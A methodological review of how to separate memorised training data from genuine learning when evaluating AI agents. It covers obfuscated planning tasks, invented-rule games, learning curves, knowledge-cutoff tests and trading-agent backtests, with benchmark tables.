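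Results have changed with reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the same problems. It solved 97.8 per cent of the originals and 52.8 per cent of the versions with misleading names. In case those published names had leaked into training data, they also made a new version using random strings, and the score fell to 37.3 per cent. But they changed the prompt format at the same time, so the further drop doesn't show that the older version had leaked.

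Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on 360 new tasks from eight planning problems. The obfuscated version replaces all names with random strings. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, versus five in the original set, so the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

| Model | All 360 tasks: original, obfuscated | 45 Blocksworld tasks: original, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20, 0 | 3, 0 |
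| DeepSeek-R1 | 157, 93 | 19, 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205, 152 | 21, 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233, 203 | 35, 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245, 231 | 34, 31 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer tasks after the renaming. The best conventional planner solved 234. Each model had one attempt per task, so small differences mean little, such as Gemini 3 Pro's better result on Blocksworld with random names. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also found that Gemini 3 Pro still performed well on a disguised version of Blocksworld, and concluded that this strongly suggests genuine reasoning about the problem's structure.

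That conclusion is open to doubt because a model can recognise a problem from its structure. In its visible reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of Corrêa and colleagues' eight problems, including Blocksworld, despite the random strings. It never identified the other four. If recognition had been raising its score, the obfuscation should have hurt more on the problems it didn't recognise. But the model solved a net seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognised problems and from 141 to 134 on the others. This is decent evidence against simple recall of the problem, though eight problems are few and the two groups may differ in other ways.

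A model can still use a strategy it learned in training after any change of names, so success on a renamed task is not evidence that it worked out its methods from scratch. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up.

### Familiar and obfuscated games in OptiArena

The same limit affects a recent comparison that found no overall benefit from familiar names. In *OptiArena*, Peng and Wang (2026) gave twelve models a weak game-playing program and five chances to improve its code, with feedback after each attempt. The games were Breakthrough, Connect 4, Hex, Othello and 2048. One version used standard game terms in the prompt and code, and the other disguised those terms without changing the rules. The contamination-sensitivity score is the improved program's capability in the familiar version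 minus its capability in the disguised one, so a positive score means familiar names helped.

The average was −0.043, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.124 to 0.043. Scores for individual games ranged from +0.139 in Breakthrough, with a very wide interval, to −0.298 in 2048, where the models did better with the disguised version. They also did slightly better with the disguised version of Othello.

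This is weaker evidence against a confound than it looks. In Connect 4, ten of the twelve models ended with the same capability score of 0.81 in the familiar version, mostly with no change from the starting program. In Hex, nearly all of them stayed close to zero. Names can't have much effect on improvement when there is little improvement to affect, so the near-zero results in these two games are weak evidence. Peng and Wang also used only one random seed in the main experiment and did not include a version with synonyms.

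They argue that a small difference, together with good performance, suggests that a model is improving the program from feedback instead of recalling a known algorithm. But in 24 of the 60 combinations of model and game, the model had inserted a known algorithm into the chosen program. Standard search methods work in any two-player game with clear rules, whatever the pieces are called. The comparison tests whether models need the game's familiar terms, but it can't detect recall of a general method.

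### When the new names make the task harder

The main objection to renaming controls is that new names can lower the performance of an agent that has memorised nothing. They remove meaning that a sensible player would use. Random strings also often take more tokens than common words, and the agent has to remember what each one stands for throughout the episode.

Debnath and colleagues replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the action and relation names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B fell from 67.5 per cent with no names replaced to 47.5 per cent with half replaced and 40 per cent with all replaced. They attribute the whole drop to how interpretable the vocabulary is. However, the extra failures included malformed actions as well as actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. Some of the malformed actions may have been copying errors, which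 have little to do with understanding or planning, so a study should count malformed and disallowed actions separately.

A glossary in the prompt can restore some of the lost meaning. It should describe what each symbol does ("z3 puts the held object down") without giving the old name, because the old name is the cue that the control removes. A key that translates the symbols back to their old names is still useful as an extra test. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the translation from Mystery Blocksworld back to Blocksworld, it still solved only 10 per cent of the problems. Missing information therefore can't have been the only difficulty, although having to translate every step may have added another.

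Token counts are easier to control. The researcher can use the model's tokeniser to choose symbols with the same number of tokens as the words they replace. If the study compares models with different tokenisers, the counts need to match in all of them, or the analysis needs to account for the difference. Repeating the list of commands on every turn can reduce the memory load, and a short quiz before play can check that the agent understands them. The output limit can also affect the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens on Corrêa and colleagues' obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so a lower limit might have produced a much larger drop in performance.

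Running a search algorithm on both versions tests whether the renaming has kept the rules intact. The algorithm ignores what names mean, so its success rate should change only if the rules have changed. Testing whether the new version is harder to read requires people to play both versions. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues had a human baseline only for ordinary Blocksworld, so nobody knows how much people's performance would have dropped alongside GPT-4's.

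The most informative remedy is to measure how much renaming lowers the score when memory can't be the cause, and subtract that from the total drop. Replacing command names with symbols lowered Qwen3-14B's SciWorld score by about 4 points before the model was trained on recorded play and by about 27 points afterwards. The extra 22 points or so are a reasonable estimate of what exposure to the original commands contributed. With a commercial model there is usually no version from before the exposure, so the researcher has to rename commands in the same way in an environment the model doesn't know and compare the two drops. This assumes that new names are equally disruptive in both environments, which is more plausible if the environments have similar numbers of commands and episodes of similar length.

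## Building environments with invented rules

A model can still benefit from a renamed game's familiar structure. An environment with invented rules removes more of that benefit because its rules have no known published precedent.

The prompt should omit the rules if the study tests whether an agent learns from the results of its actions, and state them if it tests whether the agent can act on instructions it has never seen. A study of cooperation under unfamiliar payoffs will usually state the rules, because it tests how the agent responds to the incentives, not whether it can discover them.

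### The procedure

Suppose a study asks whether a purchasing agent learns what a supplier wants.

1. Write the thing to be learned as a rule with adjustable parts. Here, each offer has six features with three possible values each, and the supplier accepts only offers with the right values on two of them. There are 15 pairs of features and 9 pairs of values for each, which makes 135 possible rules.
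2. Have a program draw one rule at random and save the seed. A person who tries to be surprising may pick something that others would guess.
3. Generate many instances that change what the agent sees, such as product names and the range of offers, but keep the rule.
4. Prove that the game can be won by running a solver that knows the rule, and record the best possible score. Then run a second program that doesn't know the rule and tests offers systematically, to check that an agent could find the rule in the moves it has.
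5. Let people play through the same interface. If nobody improves, the feedback may be too thin, and if nearly everyone does well at once, the rule is too easy to guess.
6. Search the web and public text corpora for the rule in several wordings, as well as for the game's name.
7. Keep the rules, seeds and logs private until the last run. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the rule file beforehand lets others confirm later that nothing in it changed.

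The random draw also limits how fast an agent can learn the rule from the supplier's replies alone. Each reply is a yes or a no, so identifying one of 135 equally likely rules takes at least log₂ 135 ≈ 7.1 replies on average, whatever the strategy. An agent that reliably settles on the right rule after three or four replies across many fresh draws must be getting information from somewhere else, such as an unintended hint in the offers.

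### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 hand-designed text games in which the agent receives a goal and a list of legal actions but has to discover the rules. In Poisoner, for example, the agent serves dishes to a king and infers his tastes from what he accepts or rejects.

Some of the rules are deliberately counterintuitive. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. An agent that relies on ordinary expectations should do badly until feedback corrects it. But the lunch rule may be easier to guess than it looks, because theft stands out in a list of office chores and a model that knows comic fiction might try it first.

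Agents played ten episodes of each of the five hardest games and five episodes of each of the others, in three independent trials. Ten games repeat the same instance in every episode, while the other ten change the characters, menus or layout between episodes but keep the underlying rule. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is an exact optimum for 14 games, a partly proved value for two and an estimate for four. The five hardest games account for half the total weight.

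Li and colleagues tested eleven models with the same scaffold, OpenCode, which lets a model run code and keep files. The table shows some of these models. The peak is the best score in a trial, and the learning gain is the average score over the last two episodes minus the average over the first two (three at each end in the long games).

| Player | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
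| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans peaked higher than any agent, at 84.3. They picked the top scorer separately for each game, out of 21 to 30 college students, so no one person achieved that score. The average student, who could not use code, peaked below ten of the eleven models. For a study of training-data confounds, the human results matter because they show that a player can learn these games from the interface alone.

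### Reading a learning curve

An agent that scores high in the first episode may have already known the rule, guessed it or learned it during the episode. The best human player of Primordial Soup, a game about discovering chemical recipes, got full marks in the first episode even though Li and colleagues had only just designed the game.

Improvement across episodes is better evidence of learning, because whatever the model knew from training was available from the start. If it already knew the rule, its first score should be high and leave little room to rise. But scores can also rise because later instances happen to be easier, or by luck. The remedy is to run the same model with its memory wiped between episodes and subtract:

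effect of experience = (late − early, with memory) − (late − early, without memory).

Li and colleagues ran both conditions on three models. The agent with memory simply received the full text of earlier episodes in its prompt.

| Model | Gain without memory | Gain with memory | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.3 | +16.9 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 | +11.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.1 | +5.9 | 6.0 |

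The standard errors of these effects, estimated from the variation between trials, are about 3.4, 2.7 and 2.5 points, so the first two effects are clear and the third is weaker. This is good evidence that the agents used what had happened in earlier episodes. The OpenCode results have no matching runs without memory, so their learning gains are harder to interpret.

Peak scores are a poor measure of learning. GPT-5 Mini had the same peak, 48.7, with and without memory, although memory raised its average from 30.5 to 37.3. An agent's best score over several attempts will be higher than its average even if it learns nothing.

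An agent may also improve by learning the specific instance rather than the rule. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose by 4.90 points per episode when the same instance repeated, but by only 2.23 when the instance changed and the rule stayed the same. Claude Opus 5's score rose by 4.10 and 3.51 points, respectively. Changing the instances exposes habits like that of one GPT-5 Mini agent in Poisoner, which kept serving whichever dish came first on the menu, even after the king had rejected dishes in that position.

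Scores don't show directly whether an agent has found the rule. In Haunted Inn, where the agent must assign guests to rooms without breaking unstated taboos, a Claude Opus 5 agent wrote down the relevant taboos correctly but placed guests greedily, which left no safe room for the last one. Researchers who want to know whether an agent has found the rule should test that separately, for instance by asking it to predict the outcomes of new cases.

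### When the correct rule comes from the prior

Even an agent that improves with experience may owe much of its success to training. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of training and experience in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. In their system, a language model reads a description of an environment and some recorded episodes, then writes a program that predicts how the environment behaves. The system compares the program's predictions with the recordings, prompts the model for revisions and plans with the chosen program. It continues to revise the program during three episodes of play.

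One test environment, Lava, is a room divided by a wall of lava with a single gap. The agent sees only the nine squares in its field of view. It won 8 per cent of episodes with one proposed program and no revision, and 83 per cent with the full system. In another environment, Four Rooms, it won 5 and 80 per cent respectively. Six and colleagues conclude that the results come from the full system, not from the prior alone.

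The comparison shows that revision and selection matter a great deal, but the 8 per cent reflects more than the prior, because the single proposal also drew on the description and the recorded episodes. The full system made many more proposals and used the recordings to choose among them, so some of its advantage may come from having more attempts. A cleaner experiment would add one condition with a single proposal based on the description alone, and another in which the system picks the best of many independent proposals without asking for revisions.

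Lava is not an invented environment either, since it comes from MiniGrid, a public collection. When Six and colleagues replaced meaningful names with less informative ones, the outputs still mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 runs. In a separate test without any description, the system earned no reward on Lava, so its success there depended on being told about the lava as well as on the data.

A smaller result from the same study is more useful for designing new rules. In Block, a version of Blocksworld, a gripper moves along a row of three columns. The description doesn't say whether a gripper that tries to move past the end of the row stays where it is or reappears at the other end, and none of the 780 recorded steps shows it. Yet in eight of ten runs, the system had the correct rule (it stays) before it began to play. Six and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of learning, since the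 model may already have favoured that rule.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For two possible rules h₁ and h₂ and observations x,

P(h₁ | x) / P(h₂ | x) = [P(x | h₁) / P(x | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

If two rules predict the observations equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's preference between them comes entirely from its prior. Finding the correct rule is then not evidence that the agent learned it from feedback. For each hidden rule, the researcher should list the most plausible alternatives and log when the agent first sees an observation that distinguishes them from the hidden rule. Only its behavior after that point can count as learning from feedback.

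It also helps to build the environment twice, once with the expected rule and once with its opposite. In Block, the gripper would reappear at the other end in the second version. An agent that learns should end up with a different belief in each version, while an agent that relies on its prior will be right in one and wrong in the other.

Finding a wrong rule doesn't always hurt performance either. In half of the Lava runs, the final program treated lava as something the agent could not enter, when entering it actually ends the episode. Those runs earned an average reward of 0.457, compared with 0.514 for runs with an exactly correct program. Both programs lead the agent to use the gap.

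### High scores and the effect of the scaffold

Researchers can no longer take a low score as a rough sign that an environment is new to a model. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows why. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), gave a best score of 0.50 per cent for a leading model, on games that people could solve. The foundation then reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

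That last figure comes from the foundation's standard scaffold. The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different scaffold, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long context. The difference between the two scaffolds was larger than Claude Opus 5's entire score in July. Neither a high score nor a rapid rise shows that the games leaked, because models may have become better at learning new games or their developers may have trained them on games of this type. As Li and colleagues point out, ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how well a model handles visual input, which is one reason they chose text.

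Their own results changed with the scaffold too. Claude Opus 5 peaked at 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code, its developer's own tool. Switching GPT-5.6-SOL from OpenCode to OpenAI's Codex raised its peak from 57.0 to 74.3 and its learning gain from 14.5 to 22.2. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 in OpenCode, lower than the 30.5 it averaged in the plain setup that wiped its memory after every episode.

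Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of Claude Code and Codex partly to the models having trained with those tools. Their experiment can't confirm this because it varied the scaffold but not the training. If they are right, a familiar interface can give some models an advantage even in an environment with entirely new rules. A study that compares models should use at least two scaffolds, including one that none of the models' developers built.

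### Rare languages and rules drafted by models

Researchers can use obscure published rules instead of inventing their own. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 programming problems to solve in each of five obscure languages, with full documentation in the prompt. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in the obscure languages was 11.2 per cent.

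Sharma and Chopra attribute this gap to how rarely the languages appear in training data. GitHub's topic tags listed 684,596 repositories for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for the Shakespeare programming language. But rarity doesn't predict the scores within the group. Befunge-98, with 86 repositories, had the best result, ahead of Brainfuck, which scored 6.2 per cent. Whitespace had 125 repositories and no solved problems. The designers of these languages also made them awkward on purpose, so the benchmark mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty. Rare languages are useful for testing how a model copes with little exposure, but they are not a substitute for rules that are absent from its training data.

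Having a language model write the rules saves effort but reintroduces the model's prior. For *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 draft over 2,000 games in which a player questions a hidden structure, such as a graph, to work out its contents. They ran those three models on the drafts and removed games that were too easy, too hard, or on which the models' scores differed suspiciously. After a manual review, 474 remained.

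Claude 4.5 helped draft and filter the games, then took the test and came second of seven models with 73.6 per cent. It may have earned that score on merit, and GPT-5.4, a newer relative of another drafter, scored only 49.2 per cent. But a model is likely to invent games that resemble ones it knows, and it may find its own games easier than those of other models. The filter could also hide this advantage, because a game that suits its drafter much better than the other models would look suspicious. Recording which model drafted each game would let researchers check whether a model scores higher, relative to its competitors, on its own games than on the rest.

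Games written by people also resemble older games. Li and colleagues' set includes a dungeon escape, a crafting game and a game about containing a plague, and a model will bring relevant habits to all of them, as it did with the new games in Lin and colleagues' study. Comparing the agent's early performance with that of an agent that picks legal moves at random partly measures how much these habits help. With no memory between episodes, Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 per cent of the reference scores in Li and colleagues' games. Some of that comes from feedback within each episode, but a good deal could come from knowing how such games usually work.

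### How long the rules stay new

Researchers who claim that their rules are new need to support the claim with a search. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for a set of invented language tasks. In one task, two artificial languages use the same verb endings for different tenses, so "-qw" marks the past in the first and the future in the second. The models received the rules but no sample answers, and Qwen3 with reasoning mode on sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

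Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings taken from their prompts and answers. One search, for phrases about zero serving as a word boundary or space symbol, found up to four matches per corpus, apparently in unrelated contexts. They also tested whether simple word-sequence statistics from the corpora would predict part of the correct answer for 12 versions of the translation prompts. The statistics did so for one version, a shortened prompt.

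These checks make verbatim recall very unlikely. They can't rule out a text that explains the same rule in other words, and OLMo was the only one of the tested models with public training data. The search is still worth copying, preferably with paraphrases and a few strings from well-known games to confirm that it finds what it should. (With an open-data model, the researcher can search the corpus that the model actually trained on.)

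Once invented rules are published, later models may be trained on them. Li and colleagues print the lunch rule in their introduction, along with a list of what the player needs to learn in each game, and Zimmerman and colleagues include their full set of rules in an appendix. A later study therefore can't assume that either set is new to the model it tests. Fresh random seeds help only if they change the rule itself, rather than just surface details. In the supplier example, a model trained on the paper could have learned that two features matter, but not which two.

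The rules can also leak before publication. Testing a commercial model sends the prompts, the agent's moves and the environment's replies to the provider, which may keep them and, depending on the terms of service, use them for training. Some chat products also keep memories between conversations, so researchers should use an interface without this feature. Running an open-weight model on their own machines avoids both problems. With a commercial model, the safest plan is to finish all runs on one version within a short period, record the dates and repeat the familiarity probe before testing a newer version.

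### Returning to the familiar setting

An invented environment can show that an agent is able to learn or reason without having seen the rules in training. In a familiar setting, the same agent may still rely on recall, just as a person who could work out a chess opening may play it from memory.

Suppose that agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and a researcher invents a game about sharing a well to find out why. If the agents also cooperate in the new game, exposure to the prisoner's dilemma is not necessary for cooperation, although they may still rely on it when they play the original. General lessons about sharing could explain both results. If the agents stop cooperating, their cooperation in the original may have come from exposure to it, but the new game may also be harder to understand or reward cooperation less.

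Matching the two games makes the second result easier to interpret. The researcher can give both the same number of actions and similar payoffs for cooperating, and ask the agent what each action leads to before it plays. A simple learning program with no language training can also play both games. If it needs about the same number of episodes to find the best strategy in each, a difference in the agent's behaviour is less likely to come from one game being harder. The match can't be perfect because copying the payoffs exactly would turn the invented game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

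## Using event dates and knowledge cutoffs

A model can't have learned the outcome of an event that happened after its training ended. A date-based test therefore gives an agent the same task on events from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the agent does well on old events only because it remembers how they turned out, its advantage should disappear on the new ones.

Trading agents are the most developed case, because markets produce a dated, public and exactly measured outcome for every stock on every trading day. Researchers usually test these agents with a backtest, in which the agent trades through a stretch of market history as if it were happening now. They have a strong reason to use market history from before a recent model's cutoff, because the few months since then seldom include both a rising and a falling market.

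In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found 80 studies that let language-model agents trade in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Fifty reported time-consistent splits, in which the test data come later than the data used for tuning. This is good practice, but it applies only to the researchers' own data. The model may still have trained on text about the test period.

A full test has six steps:

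1. Measure the model's effective cutoff with questions about dated facts from the domain of the study.
2. Leave out events in a gap around that date.
3. Match the events on the two sides for whatever makes the task easy or hard, such as the share of stocks that rose, the size of price swings and the kind of company.
4. Run every event twice, once with real names and dates and once with both hidden.
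5. In fresh conversations, ask the model how each event turned out, giving it only the name and the date.
6. Compare the benefit of real names before the cutoff with their benefit after it.

### Finding the effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. It measured a model's perplexity, or how badly the model predicts a text, on dated versions of the same documents. The effective cutoff for a source is the month whose versions have the lowest relative perplexity. It often differed drastically from the reported cutoff, and one model could have different effective cutoffs for different sources. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the same procedure to five more models.

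Researchers running an agent study need to know which outcomes the model can recall, whereas perplexity shows which version of a document it predicts best. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests recall with 2,226 multiple-choice questions on American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. Many monthly figures hardly change, so a model can get them right by repeating the previous month's. The paper therefore excludes figures that can be answered this way, and gives rises, cuts and unchanged interest rates equal weight. Guessing then scores about 27 per cent.

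Llama-3.3-70B's performance fell to chance for events after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so any training corpus has relatively little text about the last months it covers.

Asking the model what it knows cannot replace this test. GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of the scored questions correctly but reported knowing the answer to only 38 per cent of the full set. For facts it reported not knowing, its accuracy was 75 per cent inside its measured knowledge window and 33 per cent after it. A researcher who kept only the events that GPT-5 reported not knowing would keep many that it could answer questions about correctly.

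A single cutoff date can obscure a model's partial knowledge of events long after that date. Qian and colleagues place the cutoff where accuracy drops below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. If chance is 27 per cent and the model scored 75 per cent for those years, the midpoint is 51 per cent. A later quarter with a score of 45 per cent would count as past the cutoff, yet by the usual correction for guessing, the model could still answer (0.45 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about a quarter, of the questions without guessing.

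This is why the test needs a gap. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) offer a way to set it. They wrote 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 and fit the model's monthly accuracy with a curve that has a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. Resampling the questions 1,000 times gives a range of dates for the start of the low plateau. A sensible gap runs from the end of the high plateau to the latest date in that range.

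According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and the only strict upper limit is its release date, provided that nobody updates the weights or the system prompt afterwards. The safest choice is therefore to use only events that happened after release, although this leaves fewer events. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) used forecasting questions that closed at least about 20 months after its models' stated cutoffs.

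The wording of the questions can change the measured cutoff date. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, warns that a question that gives no date makes most models that know about the reform look outdated, because they answer with the pre-reform map by default. Each question should therefore state the month it is about.

Refusals can also make a model's cutoff look earlier than it is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) dates Grok-4's cutoff to late 2024 and interprets the drop in answer quality and sharp rise in refusals on questions about events from then on as reflecting the end of its training data. But a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events would show the same drop even if it knew the answers, so a forced choice among options is the better test.

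### Separating memory from changed conditions

*Profit Mirage* (2025) found that trading agents' backtested profits vanish after the model's knowledge cutoff. This could happen because the model remembers market outcomes from its training data, or because the market became harder to trade. Comparison with the arm that hides names and dates helps separate these explanations, because any change in the market affects both arms alike.

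Take an agent that predicts whether a stock will rise or fall, with these invented accuracies:

| | Names shown | Names hidden | Benefit of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| After the cutoff | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| Drop | 7 points | 1 point | 6 points |

A researcher with only the first column would blame memory for the whole 7-point drop, and one with only the first row would blame it for all 8 points. But the agent also did slightly worse after the cutoff without names, and names were still worth 2 points when there was no outcome to remember. The difference-in-differences estimate removes both effects:

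(62 − 54) − (55 − 53) = 6 points.

These 6 points measure memory only if names would otherwise have helped equally before and after the cutoff. Names also tell the agent what a company does, and that knowledge goes out of date. If it helps less with each month after the cutoff, the estimate is too high. If the agent recognises some of the old events even with the names hidden, memory also raises the 54 per cent, and the estimate is too low.

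The estimate needs a lot of data because it combines the errors of four numbers. With 1,000 independent events in each of the four cells, the 95 per cent interval for the 6-point estimate runs from about 0 to 12 points. Using the same events in both arms usually narrows the interval.

### A model that remembered but didn't profit

The backtest in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses most of these steps. Its agents trade 56 large American stocks in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and a rising market from January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives prices, indicators and headlines and chooses what to buy or sell. Its orders are filled at the next day's opening price.

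Five of the six models played the periods both with names shown and with names hidden, and the sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5, played only with names hidden. The hidden version labeled stocks S01, S02 and so on, replaced dates with day numbers, and started prices at 100. It also removed company names, well-known executives and products from the headlines, and rescaled dollar amounts per share along with the prices.

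Wang also asked the models how particular stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving them any market data. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always naming the more common direction. For moves after Luna's cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero. The 2022 correlations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B were 0.52 and 0.06.

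Yet GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with names than without. When Wang gave it the same market data in both conditions and asked it to forecast the next 20 days, adding names lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.047. This area measures how well forecasts separate rises from falls, and guessing scores 0.5. Wang concludes that the model has memorized information about the period but doesn't use it in the task.

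The trading results fit this conclusion but are weak evidence for it. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. But the alpha of a single run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, and two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points of return apart on average. With this much noise, the test could easily miss a gain of two or three points a year from memorized data.

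Seeing real names changed how the agents behaved. Agents that saw them had more market exposure in 38 of 43 matched pairs of runs, and their returns were 1.3 points higher on average. In a rising market, extra exposure alone raises returns, so a researcher who compares only returns could mistake this effect for memory. Studies should therefore compare alphas, or score each decision against a random stock from the same sector on the same day, as Wang also did.

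### Earnings announcements

A second study by the same researcher, using the same market data, did find profits from memory. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) had agents bet on single stocks just before 598 scheduled earnings announcements, again with names shown and hidden. One agent, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged what the market expected and then how similar companies had fared before deciding.

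On announcements before its cutoff, this agent's alpha was 30.3 basis points higher with real names than without (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). After the cutoff, it was 22.0 basis points lower. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore 30.3 − (−22.0) = 52.3 basis points per announcement, but memory probably doesn't explain all of it. The agent has nothing to remember about announcements after the cutoff, so real names should make little difference there, and it isn't clear why they would lower alpha. The interval for the −22.0 figure just includes zero, so chance may account for much of it, and 30.3 is the safer estimate of memory's contribution.

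That first figure has an interval from 16.5 to 46.2 and is too large to attribute to chance, even as the largest of a dozen comparisons. However, it comes from one run of one model. For the other three models that ran on all the announcements, named and hidden results differed by at most 7 basis points.

GPT-5.6 Luna was one of those three, although it too had memorised the events. In a probe that gave it only a ticker and the dates, it got the direction right for 59.2 per cent of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3 per cent of those after it. The first figure is clearly better than chance, but the drop is less certain because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff. The 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from about −4 to 15 points. Over all 598 announcements, the probe was right 57.9 per cent of the time, while no agent that read the headlines and other inputs did better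 than 54.5 per cent. The extra inputs seem to have made the model rely less on what it had memorised.

So for GPT-5.6 Luna the two studies agree, since in both it could recall outcomes when asked directly but gained little from names when it had other material to read. The different overall conclusions come from the Gemini agent and from what each design can detect:

| | Portfolio study | Earnings study |
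|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which of 56 stocks to hold, every fifth trading day | Whether to bet on one stock before one announcement |
| Memory that would help | How many stocks moved over the following weeks | Which way one stock moved on one date |
| Main measure | Return over most of a year | Return per announcement |
| Effect of showing names | More exposure to the market, no better choice of stocks | +30.3 basis points before the cutoff and −22.0 after it for the Gemini agent, under 7 either way for three others |

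An announcement has a name, a date and a result that newspapers reported, and a model is likely to have learned it in that form. A portfolio decision draws on many half-remembered price moves at once, and its result also depends on position sizes, trading costs and the general market. A study should therefore score single dated decisions to detect memory, but it has to run the whole task to measure how much memory distorts it.

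The earnings study also shows why conditions before and after the cutoff need to match. Llama 3.2 3B bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements, whatever inputs it received. Buying before every announcement earned 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 and lost 32.6 in 2026. An agent that always buys would therefore look much worse after the cutoff, even if it had remembered nothing from its training data.

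Wang found a different pattern when stocks fell at least 3 per cent on bad news. Agents that saw real company names picked better stocks to buy in six of eight comparisons, but for agents that reasoned in several steps, the benefit did not shrink after the knowledge cutoff. Knowing what kind of company has fallen may help an agent even if it has no memory of what happened next. If Wang had tested only events from before the cutoff, the study might have attributed all of the benefit to memory.

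### Anonymisation, instructions and decoding

Some researchers keep the old events but try to stop the model from using what it remembers about them. They either anonymise the text to hide cues or instruct the model to ignore anything it knows from a later date. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) compares both approaches with its own method, FinCAD, which changes how the model produces each token.

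FinCAD runs the model on two prompts at once. One holds the normal task with its market data. The other leaves out the data and asks the model to recall what happened to that stock after that date. At each step the method takes the scores that the two prompts give to every possible next token and combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory.

Suppose the prompt with data gives "buy" a score of 2.0 and "sell" 1.5, and the memory prompt gives them 3.0 and 1.0. If these are the only two options, ordinary decoding gives buying a probability of 62 per cent. With α at 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 for buying and 1.75 for selling, so the probability of buying falls to 44 per cent.

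FinCAD sets the strength α (unrelated to portfolio alpha) separately for each stock and date. It has the model complete a sentence about which way the stock moved after the date, and subtracts more when the model is more confident than usual for that stock. If the model is equally confident about Nvidia on every date, it probably just has a general bias in favor of the company, so FinCAD leaves most of that bias in place.

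Eleven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters traded an index fund on data from 2010 to 2020 and on data from 2025, after every model's knowledge cutoff. Li, Wang and Ma ranked the models by risk-adjusted return in each period and averaged the rank correlation over all groups of seven models. If a method removes memory, the ranking on old data should move closer to the ranking on new data.

| Method used on the old data | Rank correlation with 2025 |
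|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Anonymisation | 0.547 |
| Instruction to ignore later knowledge | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

This is weak evidence for FinCAD because the whole gain depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The published returns of the other ten models give a correlation of about 0.94 for ordinary decoding and 0.89 for FinCAD. Li, Wang and Ma report that leaving out Qwen2.5-14B removes the improvement, and they present the correlations as descriptive. Each condition also had only one seed.

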